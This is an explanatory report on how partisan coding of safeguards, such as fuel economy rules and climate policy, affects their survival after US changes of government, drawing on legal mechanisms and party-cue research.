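# How political coding affects whether safeguards survive a change of government

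## What is a politically coded safeguard, and what counts as survival?

A safeguard is a rule, test, standard or routine that people adopt to prevent harm from a technology or product. Examples include limits on car exhaust, vaccine requirements for schoolchildren and the testing of AI models before release. Many safeguards interest only specialists for decades, but others become politically coded, meaning that people see support for them as a sign of party or ideological identity.

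Political coding matters most when the government changes. The US presidency passed from one party to the other in 2017, 2021 and 2025, and each time the new officials began undoing some of what their predecessors had put in place. New officials can rewrite a rule, stop enforcing it or replace the people who apply it. Whether coding makes a safeguard easier or harder to remove is an open question. It applies to environmental and health rules, which have a long record, and more recently to AI, where much of the protection comes from new government programmes and voluntary company commitments.

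### Badges and ordinary disputes

One well-known account of coding comes from the law professor Dan Kahan and the Cultural Cognition Project, his research group at Yale. On a small number of issues, the group argues, positions have turned into "badges of membership in and loyalty to competing cultural groups". General distrust of science does not explain this, since most Americans of every cultural identity hold scientists in high regard. Climate change is Kahan's standard case. Positions on it have become "symbols of whose side you are on", as Roll Call (2015) quoted him, and what people say they believe about warming is a poor measure of what they know. Limits on greenhouse gases are therefore about as clear a badge as American safeguards offer. (Kahan had beliefs in mind, so the step to the rules themselves is an inference, though a short one.)

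Polarization is a wide gap between the parties' views on an issue, and it can exist even when people don't treat the issue as a badge of political identity. On 3 December 2026 the Senate voted 51 to 46 to cancel a federal decision on California's pollution standards for ocean-going ships at berth, according to Incumbent's vote-tracking page *H.J. Res. 210* (2026). Republicans voted 51–2 in favour and Democrats 0–42. Although the vote was highly partisan, it seems unlikely that people choose their friends by their views on docked ships. This judgement is tentative, because a roll call records the views of senators rather than voters, and the word "California" in the title may itself have been a partisan signal.

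Some of those senators may simply have weighed the costs differently, and a new estimate can change the minds of people who disagree for that reason. If cleaner power at the dock became cheap, some opponents would drop their objection. Coded opinion responds less to the estimate and more to a party cue, meaning information about which party or leader backs the policy. Experimenters therefore test for coding by changing which party or leader is said to back a policy while keeping the policy the same.

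Salience, the importance people give an issue, is also a separate matter. In a survey described on Temple Law School's policy blog, liberal Democrats ranked climate change third in importance and conservative Republicans ranked it 29th. If Kahan is right, the issue was a mark of political identity for both groups, but only one of them thought about it much. Food prices, by contrast, can be everyone's top concern without marking anyone as a partisan.

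### Paper, function and behaviour

A safeguard survives on paper as long as its legal text or written commitment remains in force. It survives in function if someone still does the protective work, with the staff, money, independence and publication it needs. It survives in behaviour if the people or firms concerned still follow the practice, whatever the text now requires.

American fuel economy rules show that a safeguard can remain in law after losing its penalty. Congress created the Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards in 1975. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets an average mileage for each manufacturer's fleet, and its 2024 rule called for about 50.4 miles per gallon by model year 2031. A manufacturer that fell short paid $17 per vehicle for every tenth of a mile per gallon. A shortfall of one mile per gallon across 100,000 cars cost $17 million,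 according to the law firm Sidley's note *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties*. The industry paid more than $1.1 billion in penalties for model years 2011 through 2020. In July 2025, Congress set the maximum penalty at $0.00 but left the rest of the statute and the rules in place.

Almost nothing had changed on paper. Manufacturers still had to calculate their averages and file reports several times a year, and a false report could still bring heavy fines. But without fines for missing the standard, the safeguard lost most of its force. Those fines had also supported a market in credits, which companies that beat the standard sold to companies that missed it, and Sidley expected that market to shrink. InsideEVs' *Congress Killed The Law That Saved You Money At The Pump* quoted one critic who said a regulation without penalties "stops being a regulation". Companies'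 behaviour was slower to change, because engineers had designed the cars then on sale years earlier to comply, and many listed companies have policies that commit them to obeying the law even when there is no fine.

The agency signed the text, NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), in September 2026. Regulators estimate that the standards will produce an average of 34.9 miles per gallon by model year 2031, according to CBS News' *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards* (2026).

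A safeguard can also stop working without any change to a rule or penalty. *Structural Deregulation* (Freeman and Jacobs, 2021) describes how presidents weaken an agency by leaving posts empty, moving money elsewhere, sidelining experts, filling the staff's days with busywork or damaging the agency's reputation. Repealing a rule is public and open to court review, but weakening an agency in these ways mostly escapes both checks, and the next president has to spend time rebuilding. The two law professors trace the method to Nixon and Reagan as well as to Trump's first term, and they note that a president of either party could use it. *President Trump's Campaign of 'Structural Deregulation'* (Freeman and Jacobs, 2025) applies the same analysis to the opening weeks of his second term. Freeman and Jacobs are critics of the practice who classify its forms and give examples, but they do not measure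 how much protective work stopped.

Independence has become harder to guarantee since June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Trump had lawfully fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, overturning a 91-year-old precedent (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). Presidents may now remove the heads of most independent regulators at will, though the Court treated the Federal Reserve separately, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). The text of a safeguard that Congress placed with such a commission can therefore stay the same while the people who apply it become answerable to the president.

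A safeguard is fragile when ending it, on any of the three measures, takes a new government little time, few votes and little political trouble. It is entrenched when it is hard to remove, either for everyone or only within one party's territory, as when a state keeps a standard that Washington has dropped. The CAFE statute is half a century old and looks entrenched on paper, but it was fragile in function, because one clause of a budget bill was enough to make it ineffective.

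Age alone, then, does not entrench a law. In *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, Patashnik and Zelizer (2013) point instead to policy feedback, in which a policy creates supporters or opponents who affect its future. Their example of success is Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. President Lyndon Johnson was confident that older people would fight for their benefits, and he manoeuvred a leader of the American Medical Association into promising reporters that doctors would obey the new law. The programme has had steady support in Congress since. Most safeguards are in a weaker position because their benefit is preventing harm, and few people organize around a harm that did not happen. A reform can also unravel without the other party taking power, as the 1986 tax reform began to do under George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when it passed.

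### Undoing a safeguard in the United States

How easily a new government can undo a safeguard depends heavily on its legal instrument, such as a statute or an agency rule. Congress passes statutes, which the president signs or vetoes. Agencies such as NHTSA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then write detailed rules under those statutes.

| Legal instrument | Who can undo it | How | Usual speed |
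|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress and the president | A new law; most bills need 60 of 100 senators, budget bills a simple majority | Years, often never |
| Agency rule | The agency | Published proposal, public comments, final rule, defence in court | About a year if fast, often several |
| Agency rule | A court | A judge strikes it down after someone sues | Months to years |
| Agency rule, usually recent | Congress and the president | Simple majorities under the Congressional Review Act | Weeks to months |
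| Executive order | The president | A new order | One day |
| Agency guidance | The agency | A new document, usually without public comment | Days to weeks |
| Contract | Either party, within its terms | Notice or a termination clause; the federal government can usually end its own contracts for convenience | Weeks to months |
| Voluntary commitment | The company | A new policy, or quiet neglect | One day |

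The 60-vote threshold for statutes comes from the filibuster, a Senate practice that lets a minority block most bills. A simple majority of senators could abolish the filibuster, and Trump was pressing Republicans to do so in the summer of 2026, according to Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026). Democrats have since been weighing changes too, though Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) points out that Trump's veto could make even sweeping reform ineffective until 2029. Budget bills are already exempt from the filibuster, and Congress used one to remove the fuel economy fines.

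Agency rules take longer to undo than executive orders, and both parties plan around the difference. In *How Trump Can Bypass Democrat Control and Codify His Agenda*, an analysis in the conservative Daily Signal, Mitchell (2026) urges the administration to put its policies into regulations because a Democratic successor could rescind executive orders "on Day One". To replace a rule, an agency has to propose a new one, take and review comments, publish a final version and then defend it in court. The fuel economy rollback was relatively quick. The administration announced in January 2025 that it would revisit the standards, proposed new ones that December and signed the final rule in September 2026. Courts can also stop an agency partway. According to Legal Planet's *Congressional Review Act* page, a federal judge in Washington rejected EPA's attempt to revoke six of California's waivers,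 which let the state set stricter pollution standards than the federal ones.

Guidance needs none of those steps. In a June 2025 interpretive rule, NHTSA (2025) interpreted the fuel economy statute as barring it from counting vehicles that run only on alternative fuels when it decides what standard is feasible. With the rule, it also announced that it would limit enforcement of the existing standards, more than a year before it replaced them.

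A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no law requires it to make or keep. It is the weakest instrument in the table, but a new government cannot repeal it and can only change the company's reasons for keeping it.

### The Congressional Review Act

The Congressional Review Act (CRA) of 1996 gave Congress a fast way to cancel agency rules. A resolution of disapproval needs only a simple majority in each house and the president's signature, and it voids the rule at once. Hart-Curran (2026), in *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*, stresses that courts may not review actions taken under the Act and that the agency may not issue another rule "in substantially the same form". Only Congress can lift that ban. The ban's reach is unsettled, and Guillén (2026) reports in *Appeals court to reconsider key Congressional Review Act prohibition* that a full appeals court agreed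 in August 2026 to reconsider it.

The deadline in the Congressional Review Act ties it to elections. Congress has 60 legislative days to act on a rule, and if it adjourns before they run out, the count starts again in the next session. A new Congress can therefore vote to overturn rules from the last months of the old administration. For rules from Joe Biden's presidency, this "lookback" period began on 16 August 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026). But presidents seldom sign resolutions overturning their own agencies' rules, so the Act has the most effect when one party wins the White House and both houses of Congress together. According to Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025), presidents signed one such resolution in 2001, 16 in 2017, three in 2021 and 22 in 2025, and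 Trump signed 38 of those 42.

A repeal is itself a rule, so opponents can use the Act against it. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, tried this in June 2026 against the rollback of limits on mercury pollution and lost (Davidson 2026, *Senate upholds Trump’s mercury rule repeal*).

Republicans have also extended the Act well past its old limits. In 2025 they used it to cancel three California vehicle waivers, although the Senate's adviser on procedure and the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, had both concluded that the waivers were not rules. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains that the Act now also applies to guidance, memoranda and land orders that agencies never sent to Congress, some of them years old. An administration can therefore no longer avoid this kind of repeal by issuing guidance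 instead of a formal rule.

### Survival is not merit

A safeguard may last because it works or because nobody has looked at it in years, and it may fall because it was costly, ineffective or unfair. When a party campaigns against a rule, wins and repeals it, voters get what they were promised, which can be democracy working as intended. The Washington Examiner's *How Congress can claw back its oversight power* (2026) defends the CRA on this ground, as a way for elected legislators to take back power from unelected officials. NHTSA defends its fuel economy rollback on substance, arguing that the old standards pushed manufacturers into designs that suited neither the market nor American families.

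The objections are mostly about method. Richard Revesz, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations under Biden and co-wrote the analysis in The Regulatory Review, complains that a Congressional Review Act resolution can only delete a rule, not amend it, with little time for debate and a lasting ban on anything similar. Freeman and Jacobs accept that policy will swing somewhat between administrations, but they object when a president disables an agency so thoroughly that the next president has no real choice. Both parties want to bind their successors. Biden's officials hurried their main rules out before the lookback period began, and the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Announces the Reset of Corporate Average Fuel Economy* (2025) promised standards that would stay sensible "even if far-left Democrats return to power".

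### Target or defended ground

One hypothesis is that political coding makes a safeguard a target when power changes hands, because the incoming party gains something by attacking a symbol of the other side, even where little is at stake in practice. A rival hypothesis is that coding gives a safeguard loyal defenders who sue, vote, pass state laws and punish politicians who give way, making it politically harder to remove than a little-known rule.

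The target hypothesis would be supported if new governments removed coded safeguards sooner and more often than uncoded ones of similar cost and legal form. Coded rules with trivial costs make the best test, since expense could not explain their removal. The defender hypothesis would be supported if a hostile government had the votes and legal means to end a coded safeguard but left it working, or failed to end it because supporters resisted. That resistance would also have to come from political identity. Representative Kevin Hern, a Republican, expected some colleagues in tight races to hesitate over undoing Biden measures that were popular at home (quoted in Brugger 2026, *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law*), but popularity alone would produce the same caution.

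A party-line vote like the one on docked ships is not evidence for either side, because ordinary disagreement about costs predicts it as well. Restoration is hard to score because loyal supporters can keep up the demand for a rule while it is not in force. Trump's first administration barred counsellors in federally funded family planning projects from referring patients for abortion, and Biden's administration rescinded the rule. The anti-abortion movement has wanted it back ever since, yet Mitchell reported that it was still waiting in December 2026, nearly two years into Trump's second term.

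The CRA record of 2025 is weak evidence for the target hypothesis. Of the 22 actions that Congress cancelled, 18 concerned the environment, and one merely restricted motor vehicles in a single national park, but that count is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the exposed rules were environmental. Lawsuits had also forced agencies to finish five of the cancelled rules late in Biden's term, inside the lookback period. Judging by CRA repeals alone would also make the most strongly coded rules look the safest. Biden's greenhouse gas rules for vehicles and power plants, surely among the most strongly coded of all, are not on the list because officials finished them before the lookback period began.

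## How does a technical practice acquire a party label?

Greenhouse gas rules are as strongly coded as any American safeguard, but they acquired their party label fairly recently. Republican voters have grown much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s. Robert Inglis, a South Carolina Republican who entered Congress in 1993, spent his first six years there dismissing climate change without looking into the science. He later explained that he was against it because the Democratic vice president supported it: "All I knew was that Al Gore was for it". *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman, 2018) quotes Inglis to introduce research on how voters in both parties similarly judge climate policies by who supports them.

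Psychologists and political scientists have pieced together a rough account of how a practice acquires a party label. At first, specialists run it and hardly anyone else knows about it. A prominent politician or a party then adopts or attacks it, and news coverage repeats the association until even people who know nothing else about the practice know which party it is associated with. Voters infer from this what people like them are supposed to think. Once they expect their own side to agree, disagreeing in public becomes risky, and doubters keep quiet. Researchers have mostly tested these stages one at a time, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

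### Most practices stay obscure

Americans fought over requiring the HPV vaccine for schoolgirls but accepted a requirement for the hepatitis B vaccine, which also protects against a sexually transmitted virus that causes cancer. They also don't fight about medical X-rays, high-voltage power lines or nanotechnology in consumer products. In *Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus*, Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues (2017) argue that such differences can result from accidents of presentation. Some risks become associated with what they call culturally antagonistic memes, which are inflammatory arguments that members of one group use to stigmatise another. The rival explanation is that certain risks are divisive by nature or because of a country's history.

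Researchers used the Zika virus to test how an issue acquires a party label, because in the spring of 2016 Americans' views of the virus did not yet differ much by ideology or religion. They showed each of 2,400 adults one of three news stories with identical health information. One had a plain public-health headline, another opened with an environmental group warning that global warming could spread the virus, and the third opened with an anti-immigration group warning that illegal immigrants could spread it.

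Kahan's group classifies people by cultural outlook instead of party. In its scheme, egalitarian communitarians tend to worry about climate change and hierarchical individualists about immigration. After the plain story, egalitarian communitarians were already more concerned about Zika than hierarchical individualists were, by 0.45 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers spread around the average). The climate story widened that gap to 0.75. The immigration story made hierarchical individualists the more worried group, although the medical facts were the same.

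Group membership influenced beliefs more among people who knew more science. People who scored well on a test of science comprehension were 27 percentage points more likely to believe in a non-existent European outbreak when fear of Zika suited their group than when it didn't. For average scorers, the difference was about four points.

The stories had no such effect on support for policies against Zika, such as developing a vaccine or giving the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention more money. This leaves a gap in the case for the theory, because policy support is the outcome that matters most for the survival of safeguards. But the result doesn't rule out an effect on policy support, because most participants favoured the measures so strongly from the start that the scale had little room to register a change.

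### Leaders, news and backlash

Inglis was reacting against Gore, and he may have been typical. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue that climate scepticism grew among Republican voters as a backlash against cues from Democratic leaders. They used nearly 200 opinion polls to measure scepticism yearly from 1986 to 2014, and quarterly from 2001. They used automated analysis of news coverage to track influences that might explain changes in it. Cues from party leaders moved with scepticism, including among Republicans, and the link was strongest for cues from Democrats.

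A record of this kind can show that two things moved together, and perhaps which moved first, but not by itself that one caused the other. A climate bill in Congress, for instance, would put Democrats in the news and also give industry groups a reason to campaign against it. Republican doubts might then rise because of the campaign. Merkley and Stecula partly addressed this problem by measuring several possible influences over the same period. They also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researcher decides who sees a cue in an experiment, so events in Washington cannot drive both the cue and the response.

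The experiment makes the causal explanation more believable, but it can't show how much of the two-decade shift came from Democratic leaders. Its paid online respondents also aren't representative of voters, and reading one cue is very different from being exposed to years of coverage.

*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compares two subjects on which American conservatives are more likely than liberals to doubt the science. How much political news conservatives took in was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change, but it had no influence on their doubts about evolution. Tesler also compared periods, countries and experimental conditions with more or less partisan rhetoric on climate, and found that opinion changed with the rhetoric. So politicians can create divisions over science, but some exist without their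 help, and a change of leaders would presumably do little to close those.

### How voters fill in the rest

*Party Over Policy* (2003), by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, is the standard demonstration that a party's position can override a policy's content. Cohen gave 48 liberal and 31 conservative students, all with strong feelings about welfare, what looked like a newspaper report on a state welfare plan. One version of the plan paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and added food stamps, housing help and college tuition. The other paid $250 a month, with few extras and a lifetime limit of 18 months. No real programme at the time was more generous than the first or harsher than the second. Some students also read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, and the others read the reverse.

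On a seven-point scale, liberals rated the plan 5.46 on average when Democrats backed it and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives rated it 5.49 when Republicans backed it and 2.69 when Democrats did. Whether the plan was lavish or harsh did not significantly affect which students liked it. In three further studies, Cohen added a comparison group that saw no party cue.

| Participants | Plan | Support with no party cue | Support with a party cue |
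|---|---|---|---|
| 54 liberals | Generous welfare | 4.75 | 3.20 (Republicans back it) |
| 54 liberals | Harsh welfare | 3.31 | 5.00 (Democrats back it) |
| 31 conservatives | Generous welfare | 3.00 | 5.00 (Republicans back it) |
| 31 conservatives | Harsh welfare | 4.71 | 3.57 (Democrats back it) |
| 49 liberals | Job training | 4.97 | 3.67 (Democrats oppose it) |

Students who saw no cue judged the plans by content, but those who saw one preferred the plan they would otherwise have liked less. Laziness doesn't seem to explain this. Conservatives who saw the cue said they had read just as closely as those who didn't, and they remembered about as many details. Liberals who knew a lot about welfare followed their party as readily as those who knew little.

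Cohen argues that the cue changed what students thought they were judging. Liberals who learned that Democrats opposed the job training programme rated it as more conservative, and they wrote more in their notes about ungenerous features such as menial work. He also asked liberal students to write an editorial for or against the programme, supposedly to inform policymakers. Among those who hadn't been told the Democrats' position, 76% wrote in favour, while 71% of those who had been told wrote against. Students in all these studies denied that their party had swayed them much. In the first study, they rated their party lowest of four possible influences, far below the details of the plan.

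These are very large effects from small and unusual samples. Cohen deliberately chose committed partisans, invented plans that nobody had heard of and presented each party as almost unanimous. In the early studies he also included quotations from politicians, so some students may have been responding to arguments. (He later dropped the quotations for another 29 liberals. Those who learned only that Democrats opposed the generous plan still rated it 4.07, against 5.20 among those who saw no cue.)

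### What people think their own side thinks

In 2014, Van Boven and colleagues ran a similar test on a broader sample, a diverse national panel of 1,056 adults. They asked each person about one of two climate policies. One was cap-and-trade, which limits total emissions and lets firms trade permits, and which Democrats had long promoted. The other was a carbon tax with matching cuts in other taxes, which some prominent conservatives backed. Half the respondents read that House Democrats had proposed the policy and Republicans opposed it, and the other half read the opposite.

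On a scale from −3 to +3, Democrats' support averaged 1.45 for a Democratic proposal and 0.85 for a Republican one. Republicans' support averaged 0.67 for a Republican proposal and −0.07 for a Democratic one. The sponsor mattered about equally for both policies, so the carbon tax's conservative origins did not reduce the effect. These shifts of 0.60 and 0.74 points are only about a quarter of those in Cohen's first study, which also used a seven-point scale. Much of the difference probably comes from including lukewarm partisans, whom Cohen had screened out.

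The label also affected people's willingness to contact Congress. Among Democrats, 43% agreed to email their member of Congress in support of a Democratic proposal, compared with 30% for a Republican one. Among Republicans, 22% agreed to do so for a Democratic proposal and 30% for a Republican one. This gives some support to both of the rival hypotheses about coding, since a Democratic label made Democrats more willing to act in support of a policy and Republicans less willing.

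Respondents then estimated what the average Democrat and the average Republican would think, and badly overestimated each side's hostility to the other's proposals. They put Republicans' support for Democratic proposals at −0.82, when Republicans were close to neutral. They expected Democrats to be neutral towards Republican proposals, which Democrats actually supported. Barack Obama may have made the same mistake when he said that 80 to 90% of Republican voters would oppose anything he proposed, even if he had copied it from their party's platform. In a second survey, in 2016, Republicans also misjudged their own side, underestimating how strongly other Republicans believed in climate change.

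Van Boven and colleagues argue that these mistaken estimates help keep the parties divided. In their statistical analysis, a policy's sponsor changed what people expected of their fellow partisans, and this expectation predicted their own support. This part of the argument is weaker than the rest because the researchers varied the sponsor but not the expectation. Some respondents may have formed an opinion first and then assumed that others in their party shared it.

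Dissent can end a politician's career. Inglis changed his mind about the climate at his family's urging and proposed a carbon tax. He lost his 2010 primary heavily, and he counts his climate position among the "various heresies" that lost him the seat. He also told the researchers about a talk he gave to fellow Republicans in Utah, where Salt Lake City's serious air pollution gave them a direct reason to care. Nobody asked a question. He thought everyone feared the one loudmouth who would turn on them, but in private people told him that something had to be done. This is one man's recollection, though it fits the survey results well.

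### When content outweighs the cue

Cohen's finding that a policy's content had almost no effect doesn't generalize. Chong and Mullinix (2019) found that on many issues voters in both parties respond at least as much to the substance of a policy as to its sponsor. Parties had the most influence when a policy was unfamiliar or hard to place as liberal or conservative, and less when people knew or could infer its consequences. Cohen had predicted that party cues would have little effect on issues such as abortion, where people already know what is at stake for them.

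*Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) reports two large experiments in which information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but effortful thinking alone did not. The finding about thinking agrees with Cohen's, since his students read carefully and followed their party anyway. The finding about information is harder to reconcile with his work, because the reports his students read were full of detail. Perhaps details weaken a party's influence only when people know a policy's consequences, and a student who reads "$250 a month" still has little idea what the plan would do to a family.

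Party cues also seem to have less effect in ordinary news than in stories that researchers write for experiments. Skytte's *The effect of real-news party cues* tested 70 real articles about political proposals, each with and without its party cues, on representative samples totalling 12,177 Americans. The effects on opinion were mostly modest. This is probably the best guide to the effect of a single article. It is less useful for understanding how a label forms, because many readers would already have known where the parties stood, even without the cues.

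Evidence from Finland suggests that parties can influence voters' policy preferences even when those voters have a lot to lose. *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, by Nemčok, Wass and Vesa, examines two actual reforms, so the stakes were real, unlike those in a survey experiment. Although citizens generally like welfare programmes, voters' preferences moved in response to the reforms that their own parties had introduced. The reforms were not assigned at random, so other events may have contributed.

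Some critics accept the experiments but dispute the conclusions drawn from them. Coppock (2025), in *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship*, reanalysed the experiments in the book *The Power of Partisanship* and confirmed the familiar pattern that a party's support for a policy raises approval among its own voters and lowers it among its opponents. He objects that the experiments measure the effect of a cue, whereas the book's argument was about the effect of being a partisan. For safeguards, this means the studies are good evidence that changing a policy's sponsor changes opinion of it, but they don't show how the same policy would fare in a country with weaker party loyalties.

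Together, the results suggest that obscure technical safeguards acquire party labels more easily than famous ones. Few voters know what a test of an AI model involves or what would follow from dropping it, so the first prominent politician to praise or attack such a test would probably change more minds than with a similar remark about a long-familiar issue. The likely exception is a practice that politicians find too dull to mention.

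### Can a label come off?

Cohen's first study produced one hopeful result that he had not predicted. Students of both persuasions rated a plan higher when it went against its sponsors' reputation. When Republicans backed the plans, the generous one averaged 4.94 and the harsh one 3.70. When Democrats backed them, the harsh plan averaged 4.59 and the generous one 3.88, though that difference was only marginally significant. Cohen offered several explanations, including that people trust a speaker who argues against his own apparent bias. The effect was smaller than that of party loyalty, so an unexpected endorsement made a plan more attractive without winning over the other party's supporters.

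In the climate experiment, changing the sponsor narrowed the gap between the parties but hardly changed average support. Democratic respondents' support exceeded Republicans' by 1.52 points when Democrats proposed the policies, and by 0.18 when Republicans did. Republican sponsorship lost about as much support among Democrats as it gained among Republicans. A safeguard that has to outlast changes of government would probably do better with moderate support in both parties than with the same total concentrated in one.

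However, this evidence concerns exchanging one party label for another, which is easier than removing a label. The respondents read that House Republicans had proposed the policy, as though the whole party had suddenly changed its position. In real politics, an unexpected endorsement usually comes from one person, such as Inglis, whose colleagues still oppose the policy. By his account, Democrats then praised him mainly because he confirmed their low opinion of Republicans, which cannot have helped him at home. The Citizens' Climate Lobby, an American advocacy group, tries to avoid this by having members of Congress join in pairs, one from each party. Van Boven and colleagues call this a promising model but do not measure its effect on opinion.

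Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each discuss a political issue of their choice with an AI model. They instructed the model to speak as a member of the participant's own party or the other one, and either to agree or to disagree. The baseline was the most predictable combination, agreement from the participant's own party. Compared with that, agreement from the other party reduced the difference in participants' warmth towards the two parties by about 11%, and disagreement from their own party reduced it by about 7%. Even disagreement from the other party seemed to reduce it slightly, perhaps because the model was always polite. Participants' views on the issue did not change.

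At least four weeks later, 1,627 participants answered a second survey, and nearly all the effects had disappeared. The exception was that people who had encountered disagreement from their own side still saw more distance between themselves and their fellow partisans on the issue. If people keep quiet because they imagine their party is unanimous, a lasting reminder that it isn't could make dissent easier. But participants found the unexpected conversations less satisfying than the predictable ones, so few people are likely to seek them out.

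## Do laws and programmes die when the other party takes over?

New governments undo some of what their predecessors built, but much less than they promise, even though party labels can turn voters against a policy. Political scientists have compiled long records of what happened to federal programmes, laws and executive orders after their creators lost power. These records track which party held office, not how strongly people associated each policy with a party. They can therefore show how much a change of government endangers policies in general, but not how much of that danger comes from political coding.

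### Risk by the year

A simple count of dead programmes is misleading, because a programme that began last year has had little time to fail. Researchers therefore estimate a hazard rate, the chance that something still in existence at the start of a year will end during that year. If the hazard h is the same every year, the share of programmes that survive for t years is

S(t) = (1 − h)^t

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 programmes each face a 2% risk of ending every year. About 98% of the remaining programmes survive each year, so about 85 are left after eight years, the length of two presidential terms. With a yearly risk of 6%, about 61 are left. Real risks change when governments do, so the calculation multiplies the survival rates for each year. Four years at 2% followed by four at 6% would leave about 72 programmes.

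Epidemiologists use this approach, called survival analysis, to study how long patients live with an illness or after an operation. Political scientists use it to estimate how much the hazard rises or falls when, for example, the party that passed a law loses its majority.

### Programmes and seats

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell ran the broadest test of this kind in *After Enactment* (2010). They followed 2,059 federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003, for an average of just under ten years each (20,159 programme-years in total). They measured partisan change by taking the party that held the majority in Congress when a programme was created and counting the seats that party had since gained or lost.

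Many programmes ended, and the risk was higher for those whose original majority had lost seats. These programmes also tended to receive less money. A majority's losses hurt its programmes more than its gains helped them. One plausible reason is that a majority large enough to create a programme is already large enough to defend it, so extra seats add little, whereas each lost seat brings opponents closer to the number they need to cut or end it.

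The spending result matters as much as the terminations, because a programme that loses half its budget may no longer do its job even though it still exists. A study that counted only terminations would miss this. The programmes studied gave out money or services, and their recipients often knew what they stood to lose. People protected by a pollution limit or a safety test are less likely to know, so the estimates may understate the risk to safeguards. They could also overstate it, because a hostile Congress cannot use annual budget cuts to weaken a rule that has no budget.

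### Repeals come in bursts

No government publication lists the laws that Congress has repealed. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) used old newspapers and reference books to build a database of major repeals from 1877 to 2012, which they describe in *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws is as important as looking*. The database includes the repeal of the Chinese Exclusion Acts in the 1940s and of several New Deal statutes after the Republicans won Congress in 1994.

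The repeals came in bursts. They were most likely when the majority party was ideologically united and had recently returned from a long spell in the minority, and each condition strengthened the effect of the other. For the Republicans who took over in 1995, the model predicted that a one-standard-deviation increase in party unity would raise the probability of repeal by 208%, roughly tripling it, from 2% to about 6% in the invented example. For a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade, greater unity made no difference.

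Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* names three laws repealed in those years: the Glass-Steagall Act, which separated ordinary banking from investment banking; Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the main cash welfare programme; and the national speed limit. These repeals are not clear examples of a party undoing its opponents' laws. Bill Clinton, a Democrat, signed all three repeals, and Richard Nixon, a Republican, had signed the speed limit into law. Congress introduced the limit to save fuel, but supporters later defended it as a safety measure, which makes it the closest of the three to a safeguard. The examples do fit another of Ragusa's findings, that one-party control of Congress and the White House only weakly predicts repeal.

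Ragusa argues that repealing a law is harder than passing one. The sponsors of a new bill can adjust its contents and trade votes until they have a majority, but the sponsors of a repeal can offer little besides a return to the old policy. The law's beneficiaries will also lobby to keep it, and the party that passed it will defend it as part of its brand, whether or not repeal would be an improvement.

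Brand loyalty of this kind resembles political coding. In Ragusa's account, it gives a law defenders in Congress, where blocking a bill is easier than passing one, but it also gives the other party a list of things to abolish, which grows longer with each year in the minority. Which effect is larger presumably depends on how many votes the law's opponents have. The database can't show this because it doesn't measure how closely the public linked each law to a party.

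Ragusa and Birkhead also found little evidence that Congress repeals laws to fix defective policy, and Ragusa dismisses legislators' claims that it does as "cheap talk". That dismissal seems too strong. A united party that has just spent decades in opposition may sincerely believe that the laws it inherits are bad, and its votes would look the same whether or not it was sincere.

### Does age protect a law?

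According to Ragusa, a law is most likely to be repealed in its first ten years, after which the probability drops sharply as the policy becomes entrenched. This suggests that a safeguard that outlasts its first two or three changes of government is fairly secure.

Part of such a decline can appear even if no law becomes safer, because higher-risk laws tend to disappear sooner. Suppose half the laws face a constant 2% yearly risk and half face 6%, for an average of 4%. After 25 years, about 60% of the lower-risk laws remain but only 21% of the higher-risk ones, so the average risk among the survivors has fallen to 3.0%. A dramatic drop probably involves real entrenchment too, since lobbies and habits take time to form, but age alone does not make anyone more willing to defend a law.

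Congress also amends many laws that it does not repeal. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) found that laws written by diverse coalitions were more likely to be amended later than those written by strong, unified coalitions, which can write the policy they want and protect it against future change. Divided government and disagreement between the House and Senate at the time of passage both made laws less stable.

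This finding is a problem for anyone who hopes a bipartisan compromise will protect a safeguard. But in this research, an amendment counts as change whether it strengthens or weakens the law. A compromise that both parties return to and improve would look unstable, while a one-party law that neither side has the votes to amend would look solid. The finding does suggest that a law passed on a party-line vote can still last.

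### A forecast and what followed

Ragusa applied these ideas to the 119th Congress, which opened in January 2025 with Republicans in control of both chambers and the White House. He predicted that its repeals would be minor compared with what candidates had promised. The party was probably more united than in 2017, but it had not been out of power for long, having controlled the whole government only six years earlier. He thought two of Biden's laws had a good chance of surviving: the CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories, and the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidises clean energy. Virtually all Republicans had voted against them, but both laws sent money to companies in Republican districts.

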